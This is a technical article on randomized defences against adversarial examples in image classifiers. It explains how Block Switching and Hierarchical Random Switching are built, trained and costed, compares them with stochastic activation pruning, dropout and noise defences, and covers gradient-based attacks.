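# Randomly switched network paths as a defence against adversarial examples

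## Adversarial examples and the first randomised defences

Random switching between network paths protects neural networks against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The designer replaces sections of an ordinary network with several parallel copies, each with its own weights, and one copy of each section is selected at random every time an input passes through. The two best-known designs, Block Switching and Hierarchical Random Switching (HRS), date from 2019. They belong to a wider family of randomised defences, in which the same input can pass through different computations on different runs. Earlier defences in this family lost accuracy on unaltered inputs, and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed HRS mainly to reduce that loss.

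An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine learning system err. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. The attacker starts from an image the classifier labels correctly and adds a change that a person would hardly notice. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 89.8% of test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% when an attacker could move each pixel value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and to 56.4% with two steps.

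### What the attacker may do and know

An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a claim of robustness only makes sense relative to stated limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify a threat model for every defence, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

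The usual limit on an attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest allowed change to the input, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice is 8/255 (about 0.031), because researchers usually rescale pixel values from the original range of 0 to 255 to run from 0 to 1. This allows a change of eight steps up or down on the original scale, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 × 3) at once. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels and leave the others alone.

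Carlini and colleagues concede that these simplified budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a system which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A system that withstands small changes may still fail under those conditions.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label chosen in advance. Every successful targeted example is also a successful untargeted one, so untargeted attacks are easier to carry out and harder to defend against. An attack's success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which it reaches its goal, therefore depends on which goal is used. Wang and colleagues ran every attack in the HRS paper as a targeted one, and the same images would have had at least as high a success rate if any wrong label had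 counted.

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure, its weights and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside the system. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort black-box attacks by what the attacker can use. Score-based attacks use the confidence values the system returns, decision-based attacks use only the label, and transfer attacks use an example made for one network against another. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, add a grey-box attacker, who trains a substitute network on the available training data and uses it to make transfer attacks.

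A white-box attacker has full knowledge of a randomised defence, including the probability of each random draw, but does not know the outcome of the next draw. This follows from a rule set out by Carlini and colleagues, who allow a defender to keep a small secret, as cryptographers keep their keys, provided that the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every input meets both conditions, but a random vector that the defender fixes once and adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

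### Attacks that follow the gradient

White-box attackers borrow the machinery of training. Training uses a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability for the image $x$, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

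$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The rule follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly $L(x,y) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y)$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the second term is largest when every entry of $\delta$ has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so thousands of changes too small to see can together produce a wrong label.

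The straight-line picture fails further from $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Smaller steps make a stronger attack. When Dhillon and colleagues used such an iterative attack with a budget of two levels on the pixel scale, their undefended classifier had 50.1% accuracy, compared with 56.4% under FGSM. For a targeted version of either attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

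The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss replaces the usual loss with the gap between the target class $t$ and its strongest rival, measured on the logits $Z$, the raw class scores that the network later converts into probabilities:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here κ sets how far the attacker wants the target class's score to exceed the others. The original CW attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, and minimises that size plus a constant times $f$. CW-PGD uses $f$ as the loss in PGD, which keeps the change within ε.

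### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples that the trainer generates during training, each with its correct label. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the loss as high as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

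Yan and Yin (2025) still name adversarial training as one of two promising directions of defence. The other is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, with a probabilistic guarantee for changes up to a certain ℓ2 size. Yan and Yin also describe PGD as the de facto effective gradient attack and list AutoAttack, a suite that runs several attacks in turn, among the classical methods.

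Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Dhillon and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 75.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, nearly 15 percentage points below the ordinary network. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Randomised defences seemed to avoid both problems.

### Three ways to randomise a network

Dhillon and colleagues argued for randomness from game theory. If attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, the best strategy for each is in general a mixed one, a random choice among several moves. Their defence, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), randomises which neurons take part in a computation. At each layer, SAP gives neuron $j$, with output $h_j$, a probability in proportion to the size of that output:

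$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

SAP then draws $r$ neurons with replacement and sets the output of every neuron that was not drawn to zero. A neuron survives with probability $q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$, and SAP divides the output of each survivor by $q_j$ to keep the neuron's average output unchanged. With 100 draws, a neuron with 5% of the layer's total activity survives 99% of the time, while one with 0.1% survives less than a tenth of the time and has its output multiplied by about ten when it does.

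SAP needs no retraining, but each run discards information. Although it preserves the average at each layer, the average at the output still changes because the network is nonlinear. With as many draws as neurons, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. More draws make the network behave more like the base model, which is the same network without randomisation, so both the accuracy loss and the protection shrink.

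Dropout at inference is cruder because important neurons are as likely to be switched off as unimportant ones. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of neurons during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them, and leaves them all on afterwards. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) keeps dropout running in one layer at test time. Losing important neurons reduces accuracy, so accuracy falls as the dropout rate rises, although training with dropout makes up some of the loss. The procedure raises the test-time rate until accuracy has dropped as far as the defender will tolerate. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a network's accuracy from 80% to 77% and the success rate of a targeted CW attack from 100% to 43.33%. SAP, at a similar accuracy, only lowered the attack's success rate to 77.78%.

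Dhillon and colleagues had also tried dropout and found that it added little. They suspected that training with dropout makes all the thinned-out networks behave alike. The two groups used different networks and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. In particular, Dhillon's attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws, while Wang and colleagues computed gradients from sampled sub-networks, as in dropout training. Some of the protection that Wang's group measured may therefore have come from noise in the attack.

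The third approach adds Gaussian noise. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) inserts a noise layer before every convolution, the operation these networks use to pick out local patterns. Each draw of the noise in effect creates a new network without using more memory, whereas storing 100 copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, would take 24 GB. The final prediction averages several passes through the network. Under weak attacks, 50 passes gave about 8 percentage points more accuracy than one.

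The noise lowers accuracy on clean images because it corrupts their features as well as those of attacked images. A network exposed to the noise only at test time classified about 20% of clean images correctly. Training with noise restores most of the lost accuracy, but how much seems to depend on the network. In the HRS paper, Wang and colleagues found that the recommended noise levels lowered their smaller classifier's accuracy from 79.17% to 60%. With a tenth of the noise, it reached 78.04%.

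That adjustment matters when interpreting their results for the older defences. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PGD and CW-PGD succeeded every time against SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise. But they had tuned the defences to keep clean accuracy close to that of the base model, which meant weak noise, and they applied SAP at only one point in the network. The result shows that these methods protect very little when tuned to lose little clean accuracy, but not how they would perform at full strength.

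### Averaging out the randomness

All three defences confront an attacker with a different gradient on every pass, and a step that suits one draw may be useless for the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the gradient averaged over several random draws of the defence. If ω stands for the random draw and $f_\omega$ for the network that results, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(f_\omega(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla_x L(f_\omega(x),y)\big]$$

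An attacker who wants an image that fools a randomised defence on average can sample a few draws, average their gradients and take an ordinary PGD step. This works because the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, provided the probability of each draw does not depend on the image. Dropout and Gaussian noise meet this condition. SAP strictly does not, because it computes its probabilities from the image's activations, so its averaged gradient is an approximation.

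Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to attack recent defences. They examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference and concluded that seven worked only by spoiling the attacker's gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had said that an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

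SAP was also among the six, with a reported accuracy of 0% at 0.031 when the attacker averaged ten draws per step. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reporting that the attackers had tested a faulty copy of the defence. The copy did not average its output over many passes, as SAP does, so the attackers had to double the number of draws per layer to restore its clean accuracy, which weakened the defence. Against a correct version, the EOT attack mostly failed, with a targeted success rate that stayed below 50% even after 10,000 iterations.

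A simpler method still defeated SAP. Adversarial examples made on the base model, which had no randomness, transferred to SAP with a targeted success rate of 70%. Dhillon and Carlini then ran each image forward through the real defence but took the gradient from the base model, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The original SAP experiments had hinted at this weakness. With a perturbation budget of four steps on the pixel scale, SAP kept 76.7% accuracy against an iterative attack computed on SAP itself, but only 50.8% against one computed on the base model. Attacks computed on the base model worked better because SAP left that model intact, so an attacker could differentiate it without dealing with the randomness.

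## How a switching block is built

A switching block contains parallel copies of one section of a network. These copies, called channels, all have the same layers in the same order. Each channel can perform the section's whole computation by itself, so the computation can change from run to run without deleting neurons or adding noise. SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise instead each disturb a single finished network.

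### One block under a shared upper part

*Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts a single switching block at the input end of the network. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has four convolutional layers, two pooling layers (which shrink the intermediate image by summarising small patches of it) and two fully connected layers (in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer). The block has five parallel channels, each with its own version of every layer up to and including the first fully connected layer. All five channels share the second fully connected layer.

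When an image arrives, a switcher picks one of the five channels at random. Suppose it picks channel 3. That channel runs the image through its convolutions and its fully connected layer, then passes the resulting features to the shared upper part, which computes the class scores. The other four channels compute nothing and receive a gradient of zero. An attacker who differentiates the loss on this pass therefore gets the gradient of one ordinary network, made of channel 3 and the upper part. The same image may go through another channel on the next pass.

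If $h_1,\dots,h_N$ are the channels, $g$ is the shared upper part and $K$ is the switcher's random choice, the whole defence is

$$F(x) = g\big(h_K(x)\big), \qquad K \in \{1,\dots,N\}$$

Wang and colleagues trained five networks separately from different random starting weights and kept the lower part of each as a channel. All five channels produce lists of features of the same length, so any channel fits under the upper part, but the entries do not correspond. The 17th feature in one channel may respond to fur and the 17th in another to a straight edge. The upper part therefore needs a second, shorter round of training to learn to classify images correctly from all five encodings.

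### A chain of blocks

HRS has no shared upper part. Wang and colleagues divide the base model into $M$ consecutive sections and turn each of them into a switching block with its own switcher. The image enters the first block, where the switcher sends it to one channel. The output of that channel enters the second block, where another switcher makes another choice, and so on up to the class scores:

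$$F(x) = h^{(M)}_{K_M}\Big(\cdots h^{(2)}_{K_2}\big(h^{(1)}_{K_1}(x)\big)\cdots\Big)$$

The channels in use at any moment form the active path. If the first switcher picks channel 12 and the second picks channel 5, the image passes through a complete network with the same structure as the base model, and the remaining channels in both blocks stay inactive. Block Switching has the same form as a two-block HRS network with only one channel in its second block.

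Because all paths share one structure, the designer needs only one base architecture. Wang and colleagues contrast this with ensemble defences that combine several different networks. Pin-Yu Chen, a co-author of both designs, explained in TechTalks' *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks* (2019) that the aim is for each path to work like the base model while the choice among paths stays random. Both papers describe that choice simply as random, so the probabilities below assume that every channel in a block is equally likely and that the blocks choose independently.

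### One draw per image or per batch

Software usually processes images in batches, so a switcher could choose a separate channel for each image or one channel for the whole batch. The published descriptions fit either method. Wang (2019) calls the active channel "randomly assigned and ever-switching" during inference in *Hierarchical Random Switching*, the code released with the HRS paper. Wang also warns in the instructions that measured accuracy may differ slightly from run to run, which would happen under both methods.

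A service that classifies one image at a time behaves the same whether the block draws a path per image or per batch, but the difference matters when testing the defence. An attacker using EOT needs gradients from several independent draws, and a convenient way to get them is to put ten copies of the image in one batch. If the whole batch shares a draw, the ten gradients are identical and averaging them adds nothing. The defence would then look stronger than it is. A tester can avoid this by running the copies one at a time.

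### Counting paths and weights

Let block $i$ have $N_i$ channels with $w_i$ weights each. Any channel of one block can follow any channel of the block before, so the number of paths is a product, while the number of stored weights is a sum:

$$\text{paths} = \prod_{i=1}^{M} N_i, \qquad \text{stored weights} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} N_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{weights used per input} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i$$

The CIFAR-10 network in the HRS paper shows how much the product and the sum differ. Wang and colleagues split it into two blocks between its two fully connected layers. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and include biases, the constants that units add to their sums. They assume unpadded convolutions, in which each 3 × 3 filter stays inside the image and trims one pixel from every edge.

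| Layer | Output size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters | 30 × 30 × 64 | 1,792 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 28 × 28 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Pooling | 14 × 14 × 64 | 0 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 12 × 12 × 128 | 73,856 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 10 × 10 × 128 | 147,584 |
| Pooling | 5 × 5 × 128 | 0 |
| First fully connected layer | 256 | 819,456 |
| **One channel of block 1** | | **1,079,616** |
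| Second fully connected layer | 256 | 65,792 |
| Output layer | 10 | 2,570 |
| **One channel of block 2** | | **68,362** |

The first fully connected layer connects 3,200 inputs (5 × 5 × 128) to 256 units and holds 71% of the network's weights. A complete path has about 1.15 million weights, 94% of them in block 1.

Wang and colleagues built versions with 10, 20 and 30 channels in each block. The next table compares them with a five-channel Block Switching version of the same network. The last column gives the storage needed for an equal number of entirely separate networks.

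| Version | Paths | Stored weights | Same number of separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1.15 million | 1.15 million |
| Block Switching, 5 channels | 5 | 5.47 million | 5.74 million |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 100 | 11.5 million | 115 million |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 400 | 23.0 million | 459 million |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 900 | 34.4 million | 1.03 billion |

Block Switching needs almost as much storage as five separate networks, because the shared upper part is so small. The 30 × 30 version of HRS has 900 paths but stores only 30 times as many weights as the base model. At four bytes per weight, it takes about 138 MB, while 900 separate networks would take about 4.1 GB. With padded convolutions, the first fully connected layer would have 8,192 inputs, which would roughly double all of these weight counts, but HRS would still need only a thirtieth of the storage of 900 separate networks.

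### What a prediction costs

Each prediction uses only one path, however many the network has. In the 30 × 30 version, that means using about 1.15 million of the 34.4 million stored weights. Wang and colleagues therefore state that Block Switching adds no computational complexity at inference, and the HRS paper reports little overhead. By comparison, the Gaussian-noise defence of Liu and colleagues takes 50 times as much computation when it averages 50 passes.

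The claim holds for the amount of arithmetic, but running time also depends on how the software organises the work. All the channels have to be in fast memory, or the system loses time loading the chosen one. If each image has its own draw, a batch of 128 splits into groups of about four, one for each of the 30 channels in block 1, and graphics processors handle many small groups less efficiently than one large one. A single draw for the whole batch avoids the splitting but sends all 128 images down the same path.

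Chen told TechTalks that the extra memory does not set HRS far apart from other defences, since engineers also enlarge networks for adversarial training, and that more robustness requires more capacity. However, an enlarged network without switching can use all its added neurons for every image, while HRS still makes each prediction with a network the size of the base model. The extra weights allow that network to vary between predictions but do not increase the capacity used for any one of them.

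In the Block Switching paper, Wang and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, storing the channels in separate places and updating them periodically so that a leak would expose less of the model. This could hinder a thief who accesses one storage site, but it would not stop a white-box attacker, who already has the weights of every channel.

### Where to cut

Both designs put the cut late, after the first fully connected layer. For Block Switching, the cut's position determines how much of the network varies. If a five-channel version had its cut at the first pooling layer instead, each channel would have only 38,720 weights, and the whole defence would need 1.30 million, 13% more than the base model. But the shared upper part would hold 97% of the weights on any path, and the paths would differ only in their first two convolutions. The late cut needs over four times as much memory but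 makes nearly the entire network switchable.

In HRS with equal numbers of channels, moving the cut between blocks does not change the storage, because every layer still has the same number of copies. It does change how much of the network each switch replaces. With the late cut, switching in block 1 replaces almost the whole network, while switching in block 2 replaces only the last two layers. A cut at the second pooling layer would divide the weights more evenly, with about 23% in block 1 and 77% in block 2. It would also increase block 1's output from 256 numbers to 3,200, and the upper channels would have to work with inputs of that size from every lower channel.

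Wang makes the late cut the default in the code and lets users define other divisions. For each block, the user supplies a function that returns the block's layers, and the program uses it to build the parallel channels.

### How many channels and blocks

Wang and colleagues varied the number of channels in Block Switching from one to nine. Protection improved quickly up to four channels and more slowly after five, while clean accuracy barely changed. Each extra channel adds the same 1.08 million weights to the network above, so later channels provide less protection for the same memory.

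With a second block, each additional path takes far fewer weights. Replacing the single upper part of five-channel Block Switching with five alternatives adds about 273,000 weights, or 5%, and raises the number of paths from 5 to 25. With ten channels per block, two blocks give 100 paths and three give 1,000. Both versions store about 11.5 million weights, because the three blocks only divide the same layers more finely. The three-block version would beat the 30 × 30 version on path count alone, with a third of the memory.

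Wang and colleagues say that designers can strengthen HRS by adding either channels or blocks, although their main experiments all used two blocks. Adding a block also makes training more demanding, which the weight count does not reflect. Blocks are trained one at a time, from the input upwards, so each block adds a round of training, and the channels of a later block must work with every combination of channels below them. If the first two blocks have ten channels each, the channels of a third block must handle 100 different encodings of each image.

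### What the paths have in common

Path counts can also be misleading because paths overlap. In the 30 × 30 version, each path shares its block 1 channel with 29 of the other 899 paths and its block 2 channel with another 29, and it shares no weights with the remaining 841. Two independent passes therefore use entirely different weights about 93% of the time and the same path one time in 900.

Paths with the same block 1 channel have 94% of their weights in common. They compute the same 256 features and differ only in how the last two layers turn those features into class scores. If an attacker changes an image so that one channel's features resemble those of another class, all 30 paths through that channel receive the misleading features, although their block 2 channels may still assign different labels. Paths that share only a block 2 channel have 6% of their weights in common and start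 from different features. The 900 paths are therefore combinations of 30 feature extractors and 30 small classifiers, so they vary less than 900 separately trained networks would.

For the same reason, it is easy to get a high path count without much protection. A version with 10 channels in block 1 and 90 in block 2 would also have 900 paths, and would store only 17 million weights, half as many as the 30 × 30 version. But it would have only ten feature extractors, so two passes would use the same one on average one time in ten instead of one in thirty.

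No single weight lies on every path through HRS, provided each block has at least two channels. In Block Switching, every path ends in the same upper part, and a later variant also gives every path the same start. This variant, described in *An integrated Auto Encoder-Block Switching defense approach to prevent adversarial attacks* (Upadhyay, Yadav and Sharanya, 2022), places an autoencoder in front of a Block Switching classifier. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller representation and rebuilds the image from it, and this one is trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The rebuilt image then goes to a randomly chosen channel. After classification, a tool called Grad-CAM marks the regions of the image that influenced the result, which the paper proposes as an additional check for attacks.

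The autoencoder can remove part of the perturbation before any channel processes the image. However, it is a fixed component that an attacker can study, and the gradient for every path runs through it. Upadhyay and colleagues report 88.54% accuracy against FGSM for the combined system. They give no separate result for the switching block, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from switching and how much from the autoencoder.

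## Bottom-up training, block by block

A designer cannot simply join separately trained channels, because their features are in different orders. Swapping units 17 and 203 in the CIFAR-10 network's first fully connected layer, along with the corresponding weights in the next layer, would leave the class scores unchanged. The layer's 256 units could therefore be in any order, and the random starting weights largely determine which order a network learns. Separately trained networks also learn somewhat different features, so reordering the units would not fully solve the problem.

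As a result, the upper part of a network works only with the lower part it was trained with. If a designer trained 30 complete networks, cut each one in two and let the switchers combine the halves freely, 30 of the 900 paths would be the original networks. In the other 870, the upper part would receive features in an arrangement it was not trained on. Those paths would probably do little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes.

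### Two phases for a single block

Block Switching deals with this through a second round of training. Wang and colleagues first train the five complete networks, or sub-models, that supply the channels. They use stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each batch of 128 images. They then keep the lower part of each sub-model and discard the upper part.

In the second phase, Wang and colleagues attach one new upper part with random weights and train the assembled network while the switcher runs, so that the upper part learns to use all five encodings. This takes far less time than the first phase because the channels already extract useful features. They retrained for five epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and for one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The channels also keep learning, but each processes only about a fifth of the images,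 so on CIFAR-10 each channel gets about one epoch of training while the upper part gets five.

It may seem odd that switching disturbs an attacker's gradients but not the trainer's. Wang and colleagues explain that each step updates only the active channel, which receives the ordinary gradient of a fixed network. This accounts for the channels, but the gradient for the shared upper part still depends on the draw. What matters there is the average. If θ stands for the upper part's weights and the switcher picks each of the $N$ channels equally often, then

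$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[\nabla_\theta L(g_\theta(h_K(x)),y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(g_\theta(h_k(x)),y)$$

On average, each training step follows the gradient of the mean loss over all channels. Stochastic gradient descent already works with this kind of noise, since every batch is a random sample of the training images. An EOT attacker also follows an average gradient, taken over random draws of the defence, but can change each of the 3,072 pixel values by at most ε, whereas the trainer can change the upper part's roughly 68,000 weights freely.

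The retraining recovered nearly all of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the five sub-models classified 78.97% of clean test images correctly on average, and the finished Block Switching network classified 78.73% correctly. The figures for MNIST were 99.02% and 98.95%. An ordinary network that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison reached 78.31% on CIFAR-10, so differences between training runs were larger than the accuracy lost to switching. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 78.31% with one channel to 78.17% with nine.

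### The algorithm for a chain of blocks

HRS needs a longer procedure because several blocks switch at once. Its bottom-up training freezes the finished channels of each block before moving up to the next. Wang and colleagues give it as Algorithm 1 in the appendix of the HRS paper, where $M$ is the number of blocks, $N_i$ is the number of channels in block $i$, and $c_i^j$ is channel $j$ of block $i$.

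- Lines 1 and 2 open two loops. The outer loop goes through the blocks from the input upwards, and the inner loop goes through the channels of the current block $i$. Each turn of the inner loop is one training run and produces one channel.
- Lines 3 and 4 begin a temporary network with all $M$ blocks and go through those blocks one by one.
- Lines 5 to 7 fill the blocks below block $i$ with all their finished channels and freeze them.
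- Lines 8 to 10 put a single new channel, with random weights, into block $i$ and into every block above it. These are the only channels that can change during the run.
- Line 12 trains them to convergence, the point at which further training brings no real improvement.
- Line 13 saves the new channel in block $i$ as $c_i^j$. Any new channels above it served only to complete the network, and the next run starts with fresh ones.

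The remaining lines close the loops and return the finished network. The printed algorithm appears to contain two slips. Line 6 gives each lower block $N_i$ channels, the number for the block being trained, instead of the lower block's own number. This makes no difference when all blocks have the same number of channels. Lines 12 and 13 are inside the loop that fills the blocks, so following them literally would start training before the network had an output. The main text describes training complete paths, so both lines belong after that loop.

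### A three-by-three example

In the CIFAR-10 network with two blocks of three channels, block 1 has channels A1, A2 and A3, and block 2 has channels B1, B2 and B3. The algorithm makes six runs.

| Run | Block 1 | Block 2 | Saved | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One new channel, learning | One new channel, learning | A1 | Block 2 channel |
| 2 | One new channel, learning | One new channel, learning | A2 | Block 2 channel |
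| 3 | One new channel, learning | One new channel, learning | A3 | Block 2 channel |
| 4 | A1, A2 and A3, frozen and switching | One new channel, learning | B1 | Nothing |
| 5 | A1, A2 and A3, frozen and switching | One new channel, learning | B2 | Nothing |
| 6 | A1, A2 and A3, frozen and switching | One new channel, learning | B3 | Nothing |

Runs 1 to 3 are ordinary training runs of the base model. Each trains about 1.15 million weights, then saves the 1.08 million in block 1 and discards the 68,362 in block 2. The block 2 weights were trained on the encoding from only one block 1 channel, so they would be of no use in the finished network.

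Run 4 adjusts only the 68,362 weights of B1. The 3.24 million weights of A1, A2 and A3 stay fixed while the switcher sends images through all three, and B1 learns to classify from the output of any of them. Runs 5 and 6 train B2 and B3 in the same way, each from its own random start. All nine paths in the finished network carried training images in runs 4 to 6.

In Block Switching, by contrast, the channels keep learning beneath the shared upper part. They can move towards a common encoding, which could make the upper part's task easier. It could also make the channels more alike, which a defence based on their differences should avoid. Freezing the channels prevents this, so only the new channel above them adjusts. Wang and colleagues report that bottom-up training was stable and left the channels "decentralized", meaning that no version of the network has a privileged position.

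None of these runs uses adversarial examples, so the trainer does not have to guess which attack the network will face. Switching can still be combined with adversarial training, as in Adversarially Trained Model Switching (AdvMS), a defence that Wang (2021) proposed in *Topics of deep learning in security and compression*.

### What the training costs

Each run produces one channel, so the number of runs grows with the sum of the channels, as storage does, and not with their product, as the number of paths does:

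$$\text{training runs} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} N_i$$

| Version | Training runs | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| HRS, 3 × 3 | 6 | 9 |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 20 | 100 |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 40 | 400 |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 60 | 900 |

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as having linear time complexity, in the sense that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of channels. Doubling the channels in every block of a two-block network doubles the number of runs and quadruples the number of paths.

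In the released code, Wang sets the default training length to 40 epochs for each block. If every run takes that long, the 30 × 30 version needs 2,400 epochs, while 900 separate networks would need 36,000. A block 2 run also takes only about a third as much computation as a full one, because the frozen channels need only the forward pass, and the backward pass that computes gradients usually takes about twice as much arithmetic. The whole procedure therefore takes roughly as much computation as training the base model 40 times.

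A trainer who does not alter the images during training could save more computation by running all 30 lower channels once on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and storing the outputs. The 30 upper channels could then learn from these outputs without running block 1 again. Storing the 384 million numbers would take about 1.5 GB at four bytes each. The training runs within a block are independent, so they can run in parallel on different machines, but block 2 cannot start until all of block 1 is finished.

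The claim that training time grows linearly with the number of channels assumes that a run takes equally long however many lower channels there are. An upper channel may need more training to converge above 30 lower channels than above three, and total training time would then grow faster than the number of channels.

### Why every path should work

Every path ends in a channel of the top block, and that channel trained while all the channels below it were switching. The run for $c_M^j$ therefore included every path that ends in $c_M^j$. Since the algorithm makes such a run for each top channel, between them the runs cover all the paths. Written out, the run for a top channel $c$ minimises

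$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(c(e_p(x)),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad P=\prod_{k=1}^{M-1}N_k$$

where $e_p$ is the encoding that the $p$-th combination of lower channels produces. No path is missing from the sum, provided the switchers can draw every combination.

A channel in a lower block never trains with the channels that will later be placed above it. A1 trained with an upper channel that was then discarded. That channel could classify most images from A1's output, which shows that the output contains enough information for the task. B1 only has to learn to extract the same information.

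Adding blocks spreads each top channel's training over more combinations of lower channels. A run of 40 epochs processes two million images, counting repeats. With 30 lower channels, each supplies the features for about 67,000 of them, a little over one epoch's worth. A network with three blocks of 30 channels would have 900 combinations below the top block, each supplying the features for about 2,200 images, or 4% of the training set.

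However, the combinations are not all equally unfamiliar. When B1 trains as the middle of three blocks, a single temporary channel above it has to process its output whichever channel is active below. B1 therefore has to produce a fairly consistent encoding whether its input comes from A1, A2 or A3. The 900 combinations under the third block would then fall into 30 groups of similar encodings, one for each middle channel, and training on one combination should help with the others in its group. How much it helps depends on how consistent the middle channels' encodings have become.

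### Clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues report the following accuracy on clean test images in the HRS paper.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.17% | 99.04% |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 78.93% | 98.95% |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 78.76% | 98.91% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 78.69% | 98.85% |

The largest version loses 0.48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on MNIST. These losses are small given that each upper channel has to process 30 encodings with its 68,362 weights. In the block 1 runs, each encoding had its own upper channel of that size. The results support the coverage argument, at least for the average path through two blocks.

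A second experiment varied the number of blocks, with five channels in each:

| Network | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One block of 5 | 78.78% |
| Two blocks of 5 | 78.74% |
| Three blocks of 5 | 74.92% |

With one block, HRS chooses at random among five complete, separately trained networks. No channel has to work with another, so this version shows how accurate the paths are without that constraint. Two blocks give 25 paths and lower accuracy by 0.04 points. Three blocks give 125 paths and lower accuracy by nearly four points, although they also made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the number of blocks as a setting that trades accuracy for protection.

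Rare combinations alone are unlikely to explain the drop. A top channel in the three-block network works with 25 lower combinations, fewer than the 30 lower channels in the 30 × 30 version, which kept 78.69%. The position of the cuts may matter more, but Wang and colleagues do not report it. If they kept the usual cut and added another just before the output layer, each top channel would be a single layer of 2,570 weights and could do little to reconcile different encodings. If they put the extra cut among the convolutions, the middle channels would have to handle five unrelated sets of image features. The experiment shows that adding a third block can cause a large drop, but dividing the layers differently might cause a smaller one.

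### What an average can hide

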